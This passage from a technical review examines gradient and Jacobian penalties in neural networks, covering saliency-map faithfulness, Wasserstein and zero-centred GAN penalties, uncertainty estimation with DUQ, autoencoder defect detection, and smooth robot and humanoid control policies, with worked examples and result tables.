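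The objection proves that logit maps can be misleading, but it doesn't prove that ordinary training makes them so. Loss gradients have a different weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss barely changes its value but can change its gradient greatly. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. The map would then be accurate for tiny changes to the input but useless for larger ones. A gradient penalty discourages such ripples, at least at the training examples.

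### Tests of faithfulness

Srinivas and Fleuret trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 with and without a penalty on the gradient norm. The penalty lowered accuracy from 78.0 to 76.6 per cent. They then took the pixels that each network's saliency map ranked least important and replaced them with the image's mean value. The penalized network kept more of its accuracy, as expected if its map correctly identified unimportant pixels. However, a smoother network might tolerate replaced pixels better regardless of its map.

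To rule this out, they used each network's maps to choose which pixels to remove from images, then tested the same ordinary network on all of those images. Maps from the penalized network still did better than the ordinary network's own gradients. This is good evidence that the penalized network's maps separate useful pixels from useless ones. It is weaker evidence that the maps explain that network's own predictions, since the test measured how well they predicted the behaviour of a different network. A map that simply outlined the object might do well for both networks.

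They advise against using logit gradients as explanations. If there is no alternative, they recommend networks trained with a gradient-norm penalty or with score matching, a related method that also controls second derivatives.

Two studies from 2026 measured clarity and faithfulness separately for other training methods. Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a layer that blurs the network's internal features. They asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate plain gradient maps from 1 to 5. They also removed the pixels that each map ranked highest and scored how quickly accuracy fell, with a higher score for a more faithful map:

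| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation is sufficient (1–5) | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust in the classification (1–5) | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Faithfulness, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Clean accuracy, Fashion-MNIST (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |

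Adversarial training raised the ratings by about a point but barely changed faithfulness. The students also trusted the adversarially trained networks more, although they were about ten percentage points less accurate on the datasets the images came from. A clearer map can therefore increase trust without a matching increase in faithfulness or accuracy.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, found a similar split in brain scans. They trained a tumour classifier to keep its heatmaps consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The heatmap's brightest point fell inside the tumour in 36.0 per cent of cases, compared with 27.2 per cent with ordinary training. Of three faithfulness scores, one improved, one worsened and one stayed the same. Earlier research had shown that the tumour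 type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour. If a classifier uses those parts, a faithful map should highlight them, even though a doctor would find a map centred on the tumour more convincing.

A designer who knows which pixels should not matter can penalize the gradient at those pixels directly. Ross does this by multiplying the input gradient by a mask that marks the irrelevant pixels and penalizing the result. If the mask marks every pixel, this is an ordinary gradient penalty. The masked version discourages the network from responding to the marked pixels, so it affects the network's behaviour as well as the gradient map. But it still controls only the derivative at the training examples. As in the tanh network, a decision could depend on a marked pixel even when the gradient with respect to that pixel is close to zero.

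## Generative models, uncertainty estimates and control

Zero is a sensible target for a classifier's input derivative, but other tasks need a different target. For example, the output of a network that copies its input must change exactly as the input does. Likewise, a robot reaching for an object will miss it if the robot ignores small changes in what it senses.

### The Wasserstein critic

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces artificial data and a second network scores how real they look. In the Wasserstein version, this second network is called the critic, and it estimates the Wasserstein distance between the generated data and the real data. This is the smallest average distance one would have to move the generated points to turn their distribution into the real one. It has a second formula, which a network can optimize:

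$$W = \max_{\mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\le\,1}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\,f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\,f(y)\Big).$$

Suppose all the real data lie at 3 and all the generated data at 0, so the Wasserstein distance $W$ is 3. The critic $f(x) = x$ gives a difference in scores of 3, which equals $W$, but $f(x) = 10x$ gives 30. Without a limit on its slope, the critic could increase the difference without bound by getting steeper. If the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, the scores of two points can differ by no more than the distance between them, so the difference in average scores can never exceed $W$. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, the best such critic reaches $W$.

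The first Wasserstein GANs enforced this limit by clipping every weight to a small range. Gulrajani and colleagues replaced the clipping in 2017 with a gradient penalty:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big(\|\nabla f(\tilde x)\|_2 - 1\big)^2, \qquad \tilde x = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)y .$$

Each training step pairs a real example $x$ with a generated one $y$, draws $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and measures the critic's gradient at the corresponding point on the line between them. The target gradient norm is 1 because the optimal critic rises with slope 1 along the path from a generated point to the real point it should move to.

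The penalty only approximates the constraint. In the example, a critic with constant slope $s$ maximizes $3s - \lambda(s-1)^2$, so its slope is $1 + 3/(2\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 10$ the slope is 1.15 and the estimated distance is 3.45.

The theory requires the critic's slope to be at most 1, but the penalty is smallest when the slope is exactly 1. For example, suppose the generated points are 0 and 4 and the real points are 1 and 3. The transport plan with the shortest total distance moves 0 to 1 and 4 to 3. The best critic must rise between 0 and 1 and fall between 3 and 4, but it can be flat between 1 and 3. The penalty discourages this flat stretch because random pairing of generated and real points sometimes joins 0 to 3. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh, 2019) credits a similar objection to Petzka and colleagues.

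A one-sided penalty acts only when the norm exceeds 1, so it would not penalise the flat stretch. Gulrajani and colleagues preferred the two-sided form because it worked better in practice. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that later studies of Wasserstein GANs favoured the one-sided form on both theoretical and practical grounds.

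### Zero-centred penalties

In the original GAN, a discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that its input is real. If $p_r$ and $p_g$ are the densities of the real and generated data, the best discriminator is $p_r/(p_r+p_g)$. Once the generator matches the data, the best discriminator equals one half everywhere, so its input gradient is zero. Zero is therefore the right target for the norm of this discriminator's input gradient at the end of training.

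Even when the generator is perfect, a flexible discriminator trained on finite samples can still tell real and generated samples apart, because the generator almost never reproduces a training example exactly. If the discriminator's outputs differ by 0.1 between a real and a generated point 0.001 apart, its slope must reach at least 100 somewhere between them. Thanh-Tung and colleagues argue that such steep slopes pull many generated samples towards the same real example. This contributes to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output.

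Mescheder and colleagues had proposed pushing the gradient to zero at the real or generated samples themselves. Thanh-Tung and colleagues instead push it to zero along the lines between them, with the same sampling as Gulrajani and colleagues. The ramp from the comparison with Lipschitz constraints shows the difference. With a generated sample at 0 and a real one at 1, the penalties are as follows for $\lambda = 1$:

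| Function between the samples | Target 0, at the samples | Target 0, along the line | Target 1, along the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Straight line from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ramp from 0.495 to 0.505 | 0 | 100 | 99 |

Both penalties along the line discourage the ramp, but the penalty at the samples does not. Only the penalties with a target of zero allow a constant discriminator.

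A target gradient norm of 1 may also be too loose to prevent overfitting in high dimensions. Two CIFAR-10 images whose values typically differ by 0.25 are about 14 apart. A discriminator can score one of them 0 and the other 1 with an average slope of only 0.07, so limiting the slope to 1 does not stop it from memorizing which is which. A non-zero gradient also keeps moving the generator after it has reached the right distribution, so the generator may oscillate around the solution.

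Thanh-Tung and colleagues tested all three penalties on a mixture of eight Gaussian distributions, scaled up tenfold to imitate the large distances of high-dimensional data. Only the GAN trained with their own penalty learned the whole mixture. The scaling favours that penalty, since they expect a target of 1 to fail at large distances. On MNIST, with five discriminator updates for each generator update, their GAN produced recognizable digits after 1,000 iterations, while the others had learned nothing after 10,000.

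On ImageNet, their penalty gave consistently higher Inception scores than the penalty applied at the samples, and both gave far higher scores than the Wasserstein GAN with the penalty of Gulrajani and colleagues. The Inception score rates generated images by how confidently a classifier recognizes them and how varied the predicted classes are. The Wasserstein GAN also used a different loss and five critic updates per generator update, so its lower score cannot be attributed to the penalty's target alone. The Inception score is also a poor test of generalization, because a generator that memorized its training images would score well.

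### Comparison with spectral normalization

Miyato and colleagues applied spectral normalization, the layer-by-layer cap described earlier, to GANs in 2018. It limits the slope everywhere and needs no double backpropagation, but its loose bound may keep the critic from reaching slope 1 where it should. For example, if half the real data lies at −1, half lies at 1, and all the generated data lies at 0, the Wasserstein distance is 1, and the critic $|x|$ measures it exactly. As shown earlier, the two weight matrices of a ReLU network for $|x|$ each have norm $\sqrt2$. Normalizing them halves the function and gives an estimate of 0.5, whereas a gradient penalty would allow the full slope. Adding hidden units to the same layer does not help, because the slope of the normalized network can change by at most 1 in total, and $|x|$ needs a change of 2.

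A constant factor of this kind has little effect on the generator, since it rescales the gradients without changing their direction. The larger risk is that normalization distorts the critic's shape. The ImageNet comparison by Thanh-Tung and colleagues did not include spectral normalization, so it compares the penalties only with one another.

### Keeping a network sensitive to unfamiliar inputs

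Van Amersfoort and colleagues use a two-sided penalty for a different purpose, to help a classifier recognize when an input is unlike its training data. Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), replaces the softmax with distances. The network turns an input into a list of features, and each class has a centroid, which is a running average of the features of its training examples. The score for class $c$ is

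$$K_c = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W_c f(x) - e_c\|_2^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $e_c$ is the centroid, $n$ its number of entries, $W_c$ a learned matrix and $\sigma$ a length scale. The score is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance. The highest score gives the prediction, and an input that scores low for every class counts as unfamiliar.

This fails if the network maps unfamiliar inputs onto a centroid, which van Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse. In their example, an input has two coordinates, both usually within a few units of zero, and the label depends only on the sign of the first. A classifier can ignore the second coordinate without losing accuracy, but then it treats the input (1, 1000) as perfectly ordinary. A penalty with a target of zero would encourage this. They therefore use

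$$\lambda\Big(\big\|\nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c\big\|_2^2 - 1\Big)^2,$$

which discourages a gradient that is too small as well as one that is too large.

They call their own explanation speculative, since the penalty controls the length of one gradient and has no effect on directions perpendicular to it. In the two-coordinate example, a gradient of (1, 0) makes the penalty zero even though the network ignores the second coordinate. The penalty also conflicts with a perfect fit. The score peaks at the centroid, so an example that reaches it has zero gradient and incurs the full penalty $\lambda$.

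Their main test trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN's house numbers as the unfamiliar images. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random familiar image receives a higher certainty than a random unfamiliar one:

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | AUROC | Training time per epoch (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 94.1 | 0.906 | 21 |
| DUQ, no penalty | 94.2 | 0.861 | 27 |
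| DUQ, penalty weight 0.5 | 93.2 | 0.927 | 103 |
| Five softmax networks, averaged | not given for five | 0.933 | 105 |

DUQ's advantage here depended on the penalty, since without it DUQ did worse than an ordinary softmax network. The penalty lowered accuracy by a percentage point and nearly quadrupled the training time, so DUQ was no longer faster to train than five networks. At test time, it is still about four times as fast as the five networks. The choice of penalty weight was fair, because the weight was tuned on how well the certainty separated correct from incorrect CIFAR-10 predictions, without using any unfamiliar images.

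The penalty mattered much less when the network was trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and MNIST digits were the unfamiliar images. AUROC was 0.948 without the penalty, 0.955 at a weight of 0.05 and 0.934 at a weight of 1. Five averaged softmax networks reached 0.861, so most of DUQ's advantage on this pair came from the distance-based output.

The evidence that the penalty must be two-sided comes from two moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. With a one-sided penalty or none, the network assigned high certainty to some regions far from the data, while with the two-sided penalty it did so only near the crescents. Van Amersfoort and colleagues do not report a one-sided penalty on CIFAR-10, so part of the gain there may come from limiting large gradients rather than from raising small ones.

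### An identity target for reconstruction

In *Noise & Pattern*, Bauer and Müller (2025) train an autoencoder to find defects such as scratches and dents in photographs of manufactured goods. They cover parts of defect-free images with artificial blemishes and train the network to restore the originals. At test time, the differences between the input and its reconstruction form a map of possible defects.

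A Jacobian of zero would be wrong for this network, because its output must reproduce every harmless variation in the input. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.50 in a training image and 0.54 in a new, equally flawless one. If the derivative is zero, the network still outputs 0.50, and the difference of 0.04 looks like a defect. A derivative of 1 gives an output of 0.54, which removes the difference. For a whole image, the corresponding target is the identity matrix $I$. An ordinary Jacobian penalty would be large even for perfect copying, because the squared Frobenius norm of $I$ is 196,608 for a 256 by 256 colour image.

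Bauer and Müller obtain the identity target without computing any derivatives. They add the same Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to the blemished input $\hat x$ and to the clean target $x$. With $r = f(\hat x) - x$ as the error without noise,

$$f(\hat x+\varepsilon) - (x+\varepsilon) \approx r + (J - I)\varepsilon .$$

Squaring and averaging over the noise gives

$$\|r\|_2^2 + \sigma^2\|J - I\|_F^2,$$

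plus a term that multiplies the error by the network's curvature, as in the earlier derivation for noisy inputs. If the noise went only into the input, the second term would be $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$, which pushes the Jacobian to zero.

The Jacobian also should not match the identity in every direction, because a network that copied every change in its input would copy defects too. The reconstruction error has to train the network to remove them. Bauer and Müller argue that this error dominates for changes that take an image away from normal appearance, while the Jacobian term dominates for changes between normal images.

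On MVTec AD, a collection of 5,354 photographs in 15 categories, the new method reached an AUROC of 99.9 for detecting defective images and 99.4 for locating defective pixels, where 100 is perfect. GLASS, the best earlier method in the comparison, scored 99.9 and 99.3. Most of the new method's performance comes from the artificial blemishes. Adding the noise raised the pixel score in all 15 categories, by 0.01 to 1.45 points. The average gain was 0.3 to 0.4 points, but this is uncertain because the figures for one category, capsules, are inconsistent.

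The ablation compares noise in both places with no noise, so it supports the regularization as a whole but doesn't show that an identity target for the Jacobian works better than a zero target. Training with noise in the input alone would have tested that directly.

### Smooth policies for simulated bodies

In control, the network is a policy that maps a body's state, such as its joint angles and velocities, to an action. In *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty*, Xie, Karol and Hodgins (2026) train a simulated humanoid with 28 joints to imitate recorded human movement. Reinforcement learning explores by adding random noise to the actions, and the resulting policies often make the body twitch at frequencies no human could produce. The usual remedy is to subtract a term from the reward when the action changes quickly between time steps, but the right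 size for that term depends on the movement.

Xie and colleagues instead penalize the squared Frobenius norm of the action's Jacobian with respect to the body's state, with a weight of 10 for every task. With an ordinary fully connected network, the penalty made each training iteration take about 1.5 times as long and almost doubled the number of iterations needed, which nearly tripled the training time.

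To avoid the cost, they designed the Linear Policy Net. A small network reads only the recorded movement and outputs a matrix $K_t$ and a vector $k_t$ for each moment. The action is then

$$a_t = K_t s_t + k_t + \hat a_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the body's state and $\hat a_t$ holds the recorded joint angles. The Jacobian with respect to the state is simply $K_t$, so the penalty is a sum of squared network outputs and adds almost no computation. The table gives the percentage of the action signal's energy above 10 Hz, roughly the limit of human control, averaged over three runs:

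| Method | Walking | Backflip | Table tennis footwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 8.8 | 26.6 | 27.1 |
| Reward term, weight 0.1 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Reward term, weight 1 | 1.5 | failed to learn | 0.5 |
| Lipschitz-constrained policy | 9.5 | 33.5 | 21.0 |
| Jacobian penalty, ordinary network | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Jacobian penalty, Linear Policy Net | 0.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

The Jacobian penalty smoothed all three movements without retuning. A well-chosen reward term could match or beat it on the backflip and the footwork, but the reward weight that gave the smoothest walking and footwork prevented the humanoid from learning the backflip. Xie and colleagues note that the penalty limits how the action changes with the state, not with time. During a backflip, the state changes so fast that even a smooth policy has to change its actions quickly.

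The comparison with the Lipschitz-constrained policy, a method by Chen and colleagues, is probably unfair. Xie and colleagues describe its penalty as $\|J^\top(a - a_{\text{mean}})\|^2$, a random projection of the Jacobian in which $a - a_{\text{mean}}$ is the exploration noise. The noise has a variance of 0.01 per joint, so the penalty averages a hundredth of the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm. Both penalties had a weight of 10, so the baseline's penalty was about a hundred times weaker.

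### Smoother world models

A reinforcement learning agent can also learn a model of its surroundings and practise inside it. DreamerV3 does this with a compact internal state of 32 variables, each with 16 possible values. Sonigra and Kumar (2026), in *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics*, add a Jacobian penalty to DreamerV3, assuming that similar physical states lead to similar next states. They prefer a local penalty to a global bound because rare or irrelevant inputs may determine the bound.

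Sonigra and Kumar's penalty acts on the probabilities that the model assigns to its internal state after seeing a new observation. It smooths the model's predictions of future states only indirectly, through a separate loss that trains them to match these probabilities. Sonigra and Kumar estimate the Jacobian norm with random projections on half the states in each batch. They reduce the penalty weight from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first 99,000 updates because smoothing should matter most while data are scarce.

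After a million steps in 18 simulated control tasks where the agent had direct access to physical measurements, the penalty raised scores by an average of 17.7 per cent over ordinary DreamerV3. On six harder locomotion tasks the average gain was 34.6 per cent. Both averages depend heavily on one task, in which a one-legged robot hops. Its score rose by 141 per cent, from 81.8 to 197.4, though the baseline's standard deviation was 79. Without that task the average gains are about 10 and 13 per cent, and the median gain over all 18 tasks is about 7 per cent. Only one task got worse, by 4 per cent, so the benefit looks broad but smaller than the original averages.

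The gains were weaker when the agent saw only camera images. Training took 1.5 times as long with the default settings. A run with the same amount of extra computation took 1.2 times as long, so hardware variation may partly explain the higher figure. Sonigra and Kumar warn that the smoothness assumption may not suit environments where abrupt changes dominate.

### Removing only the useless sensitivity

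Imitation learning trains a robot to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. In *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object that norm penalties weaken the robot's response to every change in its input. A robot closing a coffee machine should ignore a banana on the counter, but it still has to react if the machine moves.

Suppose a policy has one action and two inputs, the position of the machine and the position of the banana, and its Jacobian is (2, 0.5) in one state and (2, −0.5) in a nearby state. The squared Frobenius norm is 4.25 in both. Shrinking the response to the machine by 0.1 lowers the squared norm by 0.39, while shrinking the response to the banana by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.09. The penalty therefore acts most strongly against the response the robot needs, and only the imitation loss can counteract this.

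The method of Christie and colleagues, InneR, relies on consistency between neighbouring states. It averages the matrices $J^\top M J$ over a cluster of similar states, where $M$ sets how much each action dimension counts, and penalizes the smallest eigenvalues of the average. In the example, with $M = 1$, the average is

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}4 & 1\\ 1 & 0.25\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix}4 & -1\\ -1 & 0.25\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

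The smallest eigenvalue is 0.25, and it comes entirely from the inconsistent response to the banana. Training can bring it to zero without weakening the response to the machine. However, the method removes inconsistent sensitivity, which is not always the same as irrelevant sensitivity. If the Jacobian were (2, 0.5) in both states, the smallest eigenvalue would already be zero and the banana would keep affecting the robot.

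InneR raised a diffusion policy's average success rate from 18 to 57 per cent across three manipulation tasks on a real robot arm, with no extra demonstrations. A diffusion policy generates actions by gradually removing noise. In simulation, norm penalties often did worse than imitation with no penalty. The experiments used measured positions as input rather than camera images, so they did not test whether the method scales to thousands of pixels.

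Xie and colleagues' good results with a norm penalty need not contradict this. Their policy receives the recorded movement as a separate input, and the penalty does not limit its response to that input. The humanoid can therefore follow the recorded movement even with weak feedback from its own body, whereas Christie and colleagues' robot must choose its actions from the same state that the penalty makes it less sensitive to.
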